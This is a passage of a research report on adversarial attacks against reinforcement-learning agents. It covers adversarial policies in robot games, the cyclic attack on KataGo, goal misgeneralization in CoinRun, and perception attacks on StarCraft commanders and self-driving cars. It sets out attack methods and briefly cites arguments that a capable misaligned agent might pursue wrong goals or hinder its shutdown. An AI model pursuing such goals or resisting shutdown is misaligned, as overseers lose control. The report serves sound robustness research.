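The result from You Shall Not Pass is more informative than the one from Sumo. In Sumo, a human-shaped robot that exerts no force will presumably collapse and lose at once, whatever its opponent does. In You Shall Not Pass, a collapsed blocker can still win if the runner falls, yet the runner almost always got past a blocker that exerted no force. The adversary also lay on the ground but won 86% of the time, so the way it lay and moved must have mattered.

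In Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, the random and motionless opponents won between 30% and 50% of games. Some of those wins may be ordinary misses, because a goalkeeper who stays near the goal wins whenever the kicker fails to score. The wins therefore don't establish that strange behavior alone can make an agent fail. The experiment supports only the conclusion that most of these victims coped with odd opponents unless the opponents' behavior had been trained to defeat them.

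The researchers also recorded the victims' activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output, over 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent and used it to measure how unusual the activations against the other opponents were. The adversary produced the most unusual activations, but the random opponent's were nearly as unusual, even though it hardly won any games outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo, even other normal opponents produced activations as unusual as the random one's. A monitor that flagged unusual activations would therefore catch the adversary, but it would also flag many harmless opponents.

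The adversaries did much worse in a version of Sumo with four-legged robots than in the one with human-shaped robots. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they thought a victim would be easier to attack when the attacker controls more of the numbers the victim observes. An attacker controls 15 of these numbers with a four-legged body and 24 with a human-shaped one. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so either difference could explain the result.

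### Retraining the robots

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner could no longer deal with a normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept more of its skill, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, roughly ten percentage points more than before the extra training.

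Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had, but they did so by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently stopped the attacks that worked by confusing the runner, so the attacker had to obstruct it physically. This is real progress, though the result comes from a single game.

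### Why self-play leaves gaps

A robot can train against opponents for a billion steps and still lose to one that can't stand. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper will win 40% of games and lose 30%. Anyone who expects paper every time can win every game with scissors, but always playing paper is still the best reply to this player.

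In game theory, a player's *exploitability* is the most that any opponent can gain in this way, compared with perfect play on both sides. In the example it is 0.1 points per game. Idealised forms of self-play end at a strategy with zero exploitability. Real self-play may settle on an exploitable strategy, or cycle as each version learns to beat the last. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a large game. Training an adversary gives only a lower bound, because a better adversary may exist.

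The robots were not especially good at their games, and a small disturbance can topple a walking figure, so very strong players might not have the same problem. The board game Go offered a harder test, because programs play it far better than people do.

### Beating the best Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate its chance of winning. It also searches through possible continuations before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

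The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The attacker's program trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality. It left stray stones in areas that KataGo controlled, then induced KataGo to pass, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, those stones cost KataGo its territory. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

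Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. According to their project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. They report that this *cyclic* attack won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level at which it is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

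KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture. Both players see every stone in Go, so KataGo had accurate information about the board throughout but misjudged the value of the position. This makes the failure hard to classify as simply clumsy or skilful.

The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose.

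### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it used a slightly different cyclic attack to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits.

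Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences could do better. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on many more cyclic positions. They also ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which a defender trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the defender. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view from small neighbourhoods. The table gives the main results:

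| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
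| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary arranges the board so that KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had effectively killed survives. The network makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves this rule forbids. This may be because the same shape is harmless in most games, so training rarely required the network to learn the exception.

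Results with the vision transformer ruled out one popular explanation for why the cyclic attack works, that convolutional networks judge groups of stones too locally. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play. The rings of stones in this attack are rare when a program plays against itself, and they vary in size and in what lies inside them. Training on some kinds of ring evidently didn't teach the programs to handle the rest. People find these differences minor and can learn to defend against all of the rings.

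The defences had some effect. In the arms race, each defender learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, and looking further ahead cut one new adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. Their evidence so far favours the attacker, though, because a single new attack is enough to beat a program, and training one took far less computing power than training the victim.

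Their arms race also shows why a failed attack is poor evidence of safety. Three of the nine adversaries did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained to beat, so those defenders looked robust, but the last adversary beat them all.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has since resisted known attacks better than KataGo's usual type of network. Ju, Wu and colleagues presented it in 2025 in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, the new design reduced the measured probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. These games came from an existing adversary, and resisting a known adversary had already proved fairly easy. An adversary trained against the new network would be a harder test.

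KataGo has now moved to transformers too. Around August 2026, the Go-analysis service AI Sensei announced the new networks in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* and reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is an improvement in ordinary play, and the experience of the past four years gives little reason to assume that it extends to cyclic attacks.

Researchers have found the same gap between strength and robustness in other games. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), digital card game agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although each defence had only one such test. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against a varied population of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained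 in single-player mode. None of the methods reliably produced an agent that an attacker couldn't exploit.

How exploitable self-play leaves an agent also depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) trained new attackers against fixed agents in several games. In a game where successive versions of an agent don't cycle through the same strategies, plain self-play produced the agent that was hardest to exploit. The weakness found in Go therefore doesn't show that every agent trained by self-play has an equally bad one.

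Cooperative agents can also fail because of how a partner behaves. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied a cooking game in which two players prepare meals together. A fixed agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The method is designed to exclude partners that simply sabotage the work, so the low score points to a weakness in how the agent coordinates with others.

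### How much the attacker foresaw

The attacker in these experiments chose the outcome but specified very little about how the victim would fail. In the robot games, he set a positive reward for winning and a negative one for anything else, with no separate reward for lying on the floor, kneeling or making a runner fall over. In Go, he did not specify that the first adversary should make KataGo pass early or that the second should capture a ring of stones. The researchers watched the games afterwards to work out what the adversaries were doing, and named the attacks after what they saw.

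This is common when a system learns from reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases in which learning systems surprised the people who built or studied them, often by earning the reward in a way nobody had planned. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens. It does show that even experts can specify a reward and fail to predict the behaviour it produces.

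The difference may not matter to an attacker in a game, where every win counts the same. It would matter with the armed sentry robot, because an opponent rewarded only for getting through the gate might learn to make the robot withdraw or to make it fire at someone else.

An attacker can reduce this uncertainty by training on a more detailed reward. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write rewards tailored to each victim and revise them based on how well they worked. In Sumo, the resulting reward credited the attacker for unbalancing its opponent as well as for winning. In a second stage, the attacker earned extra reward for causing large changes in the victim's actions through small changes in what the victim observed, at moments when a mistake would matter a lot. In You Shall Not Pass, the attackers succeeded in 51%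 of games with the plain win-or-lose reward and 85% with the tailored reward and the second stage.

A reward for unbalancing the opponent specifies a kind of failure in advance, whereas the second-stage reward favors any large change in the victim's action. An attacker could in principle reward one particular response from the victim, as Yamabe and colleagues did with false observations, but could still produce only the responses that his own body movements can provoke.

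When training begins, the attacker may not know how the victim will fail, but he knows by the time he attacks, at least for the conditions he has tested. He can watch the adversary play a thousand games against a copy of the victim and see what happens each time. The cyclic attack worked in 97% of such games, and a person could learn it from the records.

The reply holds only if the attacker has a faithful copy of the victim. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than any human. Wang and colleagues found that human attackers did much better against other programs, presumably because a person who understands the idea can adapt it. But KataGo's developers made the original attack almost useless within months. An attacker who can't obtain the victim, or whose copy is out of date, would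 have to practise on the real system, and the robot adversaries needed 20 million steps of practice to find a first weakness in their victims.

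## Competent and incompetent failure

A runner that falls over at the sight of a writhing opponent can no longer do anything useful, whereas a car that stops smoothly for a pedestrian who isn't there can still steer, brake and navigate. The two failures might receive the same score, but they pose different dangers to bystanders. AI safety researchers drew a similar distinction for agents in unfamiliar surroundings. They were mostly not considering attackers, so the distinction needs some adapting to apply to deceived agents.

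### Robust skills and robust goals

Researchers usually treat robustness as one number, how much of its performance a system keeps off-distribution, but *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed using two. *Capability robustness* is how well an agent's skills survive in a new situation. *Goal robustness*, which Mikulik called "alignment", is how well the agent keeps to the objective its designers intended. An agent that loses its skills stops working, while one that keeps its skills but loses the objective competently brings about an outcome nobody asked for.

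More capability robustness can make things worse unless goal robustness keeps up. We miss this if we treat robustness as a single number, where more is always better. Mikulik suggested that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

Mikulik saw no obvious way to measure the two quantities separately, and some readers who commented on *2-D Robustness* doubted that they are distinct at all. One offered an image classifier's mistake as a pure failure of capability, and another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately". A deeper problem is that an observer can take any clumsy behaviour and invent a goal that it serves perfectly. For example, a robot that falls over could be described as succeeding at the goal of falling over. One commenter replied that people can often tell incompetence from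 a wrong aim in practice, for instance by experimenting on the system.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its capabilities off-distribution but pursues the wrong goal. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin.

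The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward during training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal its designers intended.

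A score alone can hide how little an agent responds to the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent's average reward hardly changed. The coin may still have had a slight effect, since Langosco and colleagues' agent missed it slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it.

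The agent could have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall", since both would explain the same runs. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different wrong goals.

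Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This remedy works only if the designer thinks to vary the right feature. In simple grid worlds, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that training on randomly varied levels still produced goal misgeneralization. Methods that seek out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result did better, but did not always prevent it.

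### One agent, two failures

Shah and colleagues showed both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a simulated world full of obstacles, by following a guide that knew the order.

When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they restored the view but replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and kept incurring penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received.

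The researchers made these changes to study generalization, but an attacker could make either one by flipping the agent's video feed or sending in a false guide. The flip broke the link between the agent's movements and what it saw, which all its skills depended on. The false guide left that link intact and corrupted one piece of information. To cause a competent failure, an attacker would presumably have to preserve the regularities that the victim's skills rely on.

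Tests on small camera-guided cars fit this account. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked the cars' steering in several ways. An iterated version of the fast gradient sign method often made the steering oscillate rapidly. When they projected false lane lines onto the track, the cars also went off course, but they did so by responding to the lines as they would to real ones. The gradient attack's calculations ran inside the control loop and slowed it down, which may have caused some of the oscillation.

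### Three outcomes of deception

Mikulik and the goal misgeneralization papers examine whether an agent keeps its skills and its goal. Deception can also make the agent's picture of the world wrong. The following division, introduced in this report, accounts for this third kind of failure.

- *Loss of skill*: the agent can no longer act effectively towards any goal. This is incompetent failure.
- *Skilful action on a false picture*: the agent does what its owner would want if the world were as it appears.
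- *Skilful pursuit of a wrong goal*: the agent works effectively towards something its owner doesn't want, and would do so even with a true picture.

Competent failure covers both outcomes in which the agent acts skilfully. The two need different fixes. Better sensors might correct an agent's false picture of its surroundings, but they would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because the coin was already on its screen.

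### An observer's test

An observer can first ask whether a deceived agent's behaviour would be sensible if the false observation were true. For a self-driving car, braking hard would be sensible if there were a pedestrian ahead, but swinging the wheel from side to side would almost never be.

The observer can then put a barrier in the agent's way. An agent that is still working towards a goal will go round it or try another route, whereas one that has lost its skill will push against it or wander off. The same test shows whether a robot that is supposedly an expert at falling over is trying to fall. If falling were its goal, it would find another way to fall when someone propped it up.

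Langosco and colleagues tried a formal version of this idea. They compared two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum measures how well the path fits an agent heading for some goal $R$, averaged over the possible goals. The right-hand sum measures how well it fits a fixed set of reflexes $d$, such as "turn left when facing a wall". The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or set of reflexes was beforehand. If the reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a 20-by-20 grid, paths to the wrong square got a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and paths that imitated a loss of skill got about 7%. The researchers scripted these paths to be clear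 examples, and they say the sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments.

Neither question distinguishes a false picture from a wrong goal when both lead to the same behaviour. To tell them apart, the observer has to correct the picture and see what changes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines belief this way: an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. In the paper's example, an agent would attack an opponent it knew was weak but not one it knew was strong, so if it holds back from a weak opponent that is bluffing, it believes the opponent is strong. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that if an agent acts the same way whether a statement is true or false, its behaviour can't reveal what it believes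 about the statement.

| Outcome | Sensible if the observation were true? | Gets round obstacles? | Does correcting the picture help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | No | No | Often |
| Skilful action on a false picture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skilful pursuit of a wrong goal | Only for some other goal | Yes | No |

An owner with a simulator and a copy of the agent can investigate all of these questions. A witness to a single incident usually can't, because they see only one run, with whatever obstacles happened to be there.

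### Hard cases

The falling runner had accurate information about its opponent, and falling made no sense wherever that opponent lay, so the runner had lost its skill. The case of the Sumo robot that toppled while trying to tackle a kneeling opponent is less clear, because tackling is a reasonable aim in Sumo, but the robot failed to carry it out. KataGo's loss of its ring of stones also counts as a loss of skill, but only in one kind of position, since it kept playing well elsewhere.

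A defence battery that accurately shoots down a decoy may have mistaken it for a missile and responded as it should to a real one, or it may have learned to shoot at anything shaped like a missile. Either way, it would fire and correct its aim when the decoy turned. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to give the battery evidence that the target is a decoy and see whether it holds its fire. If none of its sensors can register the difference, its behaviour can't show which explanation is right, and whoever launched the decoy has no reason to care.

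*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) reports that a projected image of a pedestrian made Tesla's Autopilot brake, and that a fake road sign hidden in a billboard advertisement made it stop in the middle of a road. The car responded well to its conclusion that a person was ahead, since an owner would want it to brake for a real pedestrian. Its mistake was in reaching that conclusion. The camera recorded a flat image that flickered on and off, and some of the images appeared for only a few milliseconds, which no real pedestrian does. Whether braking was correct therefore depends on whether "the observation" means the car's conclusion or everything the camera recorded.

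An observer also can't learn much from the braking, because a confused car might stop too. Moving the projected pedestrian from the road to the pavement would help distinguish the two cases, since a car responding to a pedestrian should then drive on.

The same kind of failure can produce the opposite behaviour when an adversary hides an object. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers placed a mirror between a parked car's LiDAR and a traffic cone, and the cone vanished from the sensor's data at every angle they tried. The experiment tested only the sensor, but a car relying on it would presumably have kept its lane and speed until it hit the cone.

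The hardest failure to classify is that of an agent that an attacker steers step by step to a chosen state, as in the enchanting attack. Each action is a poor response to the nearly unchanged image the agent receives, but the sequence of actions looks like skilful pursuit of a wrong goal. The agent even seems to recover from setbacks, because the attacker replans. The agent has lost its own skill, but together with the attacker it forms a competent agent with the attacker's goal. An observer who tests how the agent handles obstacles therefore has to find out whether the agent or the attacker is adapting. If an attacker instead led a car along with a series of believable false road signs, the car itself would be adapting, because it would find its own way round obstacles.

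### Whether competence makes failure more dangerous

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization might be the more dangerous failure, because an agent can use its intact skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Mikulik adds that a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent that gets better at predicting the results of its actions should become less clumsy, but could also become better at pursuing the wrong goal.

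Much of this also applies when an agent's picture of the world is false. Suppose a sentry gun that hits its target 90% of the time mistakes a passing truck for an attacker. If the truck fills two degrees of the horizon, a shot in a random direction would hit it about once in 180 tries, so the gun's accuracy makes it 162 times as likely to hit the truck as firing at random would.

A working system can also spread its error to others. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes a connected car that mistakes an optical illusion for a real obstacle. The car brakes hard and sends emergency warnings to vehicles within 300 metres, which then brake and change route. It can send these false warnings only because its software is still working.

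But the evidence that incompetent failure is mild comes from environments where it can do little harm. In Shah and colleagues' simulation, doing nothing or moving at random usually earned a reward of 0 or 1, because there were no people to hit. A CoinRun agent that loses its skill kills only itself. On a real street, a car that swerves out of confusion hits just as hard as one that swerves by design, and a shot in any direction may hit someone if the sentry gun is in a crowded square. The point about resisting shutdown also applies only to agents that can act against the people trying to stop them, which a braking car can't do.

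*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of language models into bias, where a model goes wrong in the same way each time, and variance, where it goes wrong differently from run to run. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

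This result is evidence against treating competent failure as the normal case, but it doesn't transfer directly to deception. Nobody was attacking the models, and an attacker who sends the same false picture every time might well make the models' errors more consistent. High variance also doesn't imply incompetence, since a gun could accurately hit a different wrong target in each run.

### Which failure is easier to foresee

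Anyone who knows what the agent has been tricked into perceiving and what its goal is can often predict a competent failure without seeing inside the network. Someone who projects an image of a pedestrian expects the car to brake because its makers built it to brake for pedestrians. By contrast, someone who adds noise to a Pong frame needs the network's weights, or a very good copy, to predict which way the paddle will move.

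*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence that skilled behaviour in unfamiliar settings is predictable. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairings, which included colours and shapes it had never seen. A simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Brown and Young could also predict preferences with good accuracy from an agent's training history alone. Goals learned early in training often persisted after the agent had been trained on something else.

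We can know that an agent will pursue some goal without knowing which one. Brown and Young's agents usually favoured an object's shape over its colour. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Someone who had seen only one of these results could easily have predicted the other incorrectly.

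A failure can also be predictable and lethal. If an attacker makes a visitor look like an armed intruder, the sentry robot will probably fire, as the attacker should expect. An attacker who wants nobody hurt has to choose a false scene in which the correct response is harmless, such as an empty gate.

The attacker also has to deliver that picture accurately. *Seeing is Deceiving* used mirrors to hide real objects and create phantom ones. With the mirrors tilted at 60 degrees, the phantom appeared early and stayed in view as the car approached. At 30 degrees, it appeared suddenly and briefly, close to the car. A self-driving car might slow gently for the early phantom and brake hard for the sudden one, so an attacker who set the wrong angle could cause a crash when he meant to cause a delay.

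## What deceived agents do in simulated combat

Researchers have attacked the perception of many agents trained to fight, nearly all of them in StarCraft II, a video game in which armies battle on a map in real time. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether false observations make a combat agent more aggressive. The deceived agents lost far more often. On one map, they retreated from an enemy they would normally have hunted down. Researchers did not measure aggression in most of the other experiments.

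### What an agent can do in StarCraft

The usual test is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles between a team of trained agents and a team run by the game's built-in program. Each agent controls one unit and observes the distance, position, health and type of nearby units. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) lists the actions available to each agent: do nothing, stop, move north, south, east or west, or attack a particular enemy within shooting range. Agents therefore cannot choose to fire on a teammate or a bystander.

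"Aggression" could mean attacking more often, attacking first, chasing a retreating enemy, or attacking someone who isn't an enemy. In SMAC, agents can attack only enemies. The other kinds of aggression have little room to increase, because agents earn their reward by damaging and killing enemies and by winning. A well-trained team already attacks whenever that helps it win, so most changes to its behaviour will make it fight less or worse.

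### A commander that can only wait or attack

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory trained a single agent to command a whole force. They built two StarCraft maps from real terrain and adjusted the units to resemble tanks, infantry and aircraft. On the TigerClaw map, the agent's Blue force has to cross a dry riverbed and defeat a Red force defending the other side. On the other map, Blue defends Fort Irwin against a Red force that searches for it.

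The agent gives orders in turn to five groups, such as the tanks or the aircraft. It can order a group to do nothing or to attack one of nine areas of the map. An attacking group travels to its assigned area and fires at any enemy in range on the way. A wrong order therefore leaves a group idle or sends it to attack in the wrong place or at the wrong time. The agent cannot order a group to retreat or hold fire, so it can pull a group back only by ordering it to "attack" somewhere behind its own lines.

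The attacker had white-box access and used the fast gradient sign method to perturb the agent's map image and a list of 287 other numbers, usually with a cap of 0.1. The researchers took observations from a normal TigerClaw game and compared the policy's orders with and without the perturbation. At step 10, the most likely order changed from attacking one area to attacking another. At step 21 it changed from attacking to doing nothing, and at step 100 from doing nothing to attacking.

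The change at step 100 is the closest this study comes to showing added aggression. By then Blue had normally destroyed most of Red, and the undisturbed agent would have left the group where it was. The new order sent the group to an area with no Red troops, as many of the perturbed orders did over five games. Such an order would waste time in StarCraft but could be much worse where civilians live. Dabholkar and colleagues discuss where the orders sent the troops, but not whether attack orders became more common overall.

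The researchers also kept the attack running throughout 100 complete games. On TigerClaw, Blue lost more troops than usual and killed fewer enemies. Its aircraft, which it needs to win, finished with 2% of their health on average, while Red's finished with 77%. Replays showed troops moving back and forth around one spot and aircraft straying off course.

At Fort Irwin, Blue normally pursued Red aggressively to destroy it. When deceived, Blue retreated to the bottom of the map, away from the advancing Red force. The two sides often didn't meet, so Red kept much more of its health and Blue's casualties rose only slightly. The deceived commander was clearly less aggressive here, but counting its attack orders would not have shown this. Only an attack order can move troops, so the commander must have retreated by ordering attacks.

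### Why a worse commander was harder to mislead

Dabholkar and colleagues trained their agents with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A3C. On TigerClaw, the A3C agent scored much lower than the PPO agent even without an attack, and perturbations changed its score far less. To test whether the algorithm was responsible, the researchers trained another PPO agent for only 1 million steps, compared with about 40 million for the original. This agent played about as badly as the A3C agent and was about as resistant to the attack, so the A3C agent's resistance seems to have come from its poor training.

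The researchers then altered one observation at random 10,000 times within the 0.1 cap and measured how much each policy's output changed. The two weak policies' output hardly ever changed, while the fully trained policy's often did. An agent that gives nearly the same orders whatever it observes is hard to mislead, but it can't respond well to the enemy either. Stopping training early is therefore a weak defence, and an army would presumably want to deploy the well-trained agent, which the attack affects most.

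Most of the damage came through the map image. Small perturbations to the list of 287 numbers alone did little harm, whereas perturbing only the image did about as much harm as perturbing both. The image has 65,536 pixels, so small changes can add up across many more inputs, and it also shows where the troops are.

### Teams that fight badly

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked teams in which a separate agent controls each unit. They compared two common training algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO. QMIX trains each agent to estimate the value of its actions and, during training, combines these estimates into one for the team. MAPPO trains each agent to assign a probability to each action, using a critic with access to the whole game during training. With either algorithm, each agent fights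 using only its own observations.

The attacker used the fast gradient sign method with a cap of 0.05 to make each agent's favoured action less likely. On one map, both sides had two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight up close. On the other, both had eleven Marines. The table gives averages over 32 games against the built-in program at its hardest setting:

| Map and algorithm | Win rate, normal | Win rate, attacked | Own units lost, normal | Own units lost, attacked | Enemies killed, normal | Enemies killed, attacked |
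|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkers and Zealots, QMIX | 96.88% | 9.38% | 0.84 | 4.72 | 4.94 | 1.69 |
| Stalkers and Zealots, MAPPO | 100% | 65.62% | 0.84 | 3.34 | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Marines, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 10.94 | 11.00 | 5.53 |
| Marines, MAPPO | 100% | 31.25% | 2.81 | 9.69 | 11.00 | 8.66 |

With Stalkers and Zealots, the QMIX team normally killed about six enemies for each unit it lost. Under adversarial attack, it lost nearly three units for each enemy it killed. MAPPO held up much better on both maps. Guo and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how the two algorithms train a team, because the networks the agents use in battle have the same structure.

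The kill counts fell in every row, but we can't tell from this whether the agents became timid or reckless, because a unit that hesitated and one that charged the enemy alone would both die quickly and kill little. The counts also couldn't have risen much, since the teams were already killing almost every enemy. In the replays, the agents still seemed to be trying to fight normally, but their actions were chaotic and they failed to cooperate. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the attack's objective, which only makes the best action less likely, so the agents choose other actions, some of which still work.

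Guo and colleagues also tried corrupting the reward during training while leaving the agents' observations accurate. In each training game, they reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards. The largest rewards came from hurting and killing enemies, so the agents learned to avoid doing that, while dying still reduced their reward. The resulting teams never won and killed at most 0.16 enemies per game on average. The researchers describe them as fleeing, but the MAPPO team of Marines lost all eleven units in every game.

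Perturbed observations disrupted the team's skills. Corrupted rewards gave the agents a consistent aim that their owner didn't want, which is closer to a competent failure, and these agents were less violent than those with perturbed observations. An attacker could presumably make agents more violent by corrupting the rewards to favour killing, though they already earned most of their reward by killing.

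### One deceived member of a team

An attacker may be able to reach only one unit's sensors. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) tested such an attack on a QMIX team of two Stalkers and three Zealots by changing only what one Stalker observed.

Many wrong actions by that Stalker would do the team little harm, so the attacker has to find the harmful ones. The attacker can't rely on QMIX's own estimate of the team's reward for this, because QMIX learned that estimate on the assumption that every agent chooses its best action. The attack therefore has two steps, much like Qiaoben and colleagues' attack on single agents. The attacker first trains a separate policy to choose the Stalker's actions so that the whole team earns as little reward as possible, while the other four agents keep their normal policies. During the game,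 the attacker perturbs the Stalker's observation until it takes the action that the separate policy has chosen.

The perturbation was hard to find because the Stalker observes only 96 numbers, and changing one of them often moves the estimated values of all its actions in the same direction. For example, increasing its health reading can raise them all, because a healthier unit can expect a better result whatever it does. The researchers solved this by changing two numbers at a time, searching for the pair that would best raise the value of the target action while lowering the values of the others. If small changes failed, they tried larger ones. They also penalised the policy from the first step for choosing target actions that the Stalker valued much less than its highest-valued action, because these were the hardest to induce.

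To see how much harm one unit could do, they first controlled the Stalker directly, for 500 games with each method:

| Where the Stalker's actions come from | Average team reward | Team's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random choice | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Always the action it values least | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| A policy trained to hurt the team | 9.35 | 0% |

The full attack, which changed only the Stalker's observations, did almost as much damage as direct control. The team won no games, and its reward fell to about 9.4. The ordinary fast gradient sign method was much weaker. Under that attack the team still won 28.7% of its games, more than if the Stalker had acted at random.

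The successful perturbations were large enough that a commander who could see the Stalker's readings might well notice them. The 96 numbers each run from −1 to 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average at each step, about the same as moving eight of the numbers by half their range.

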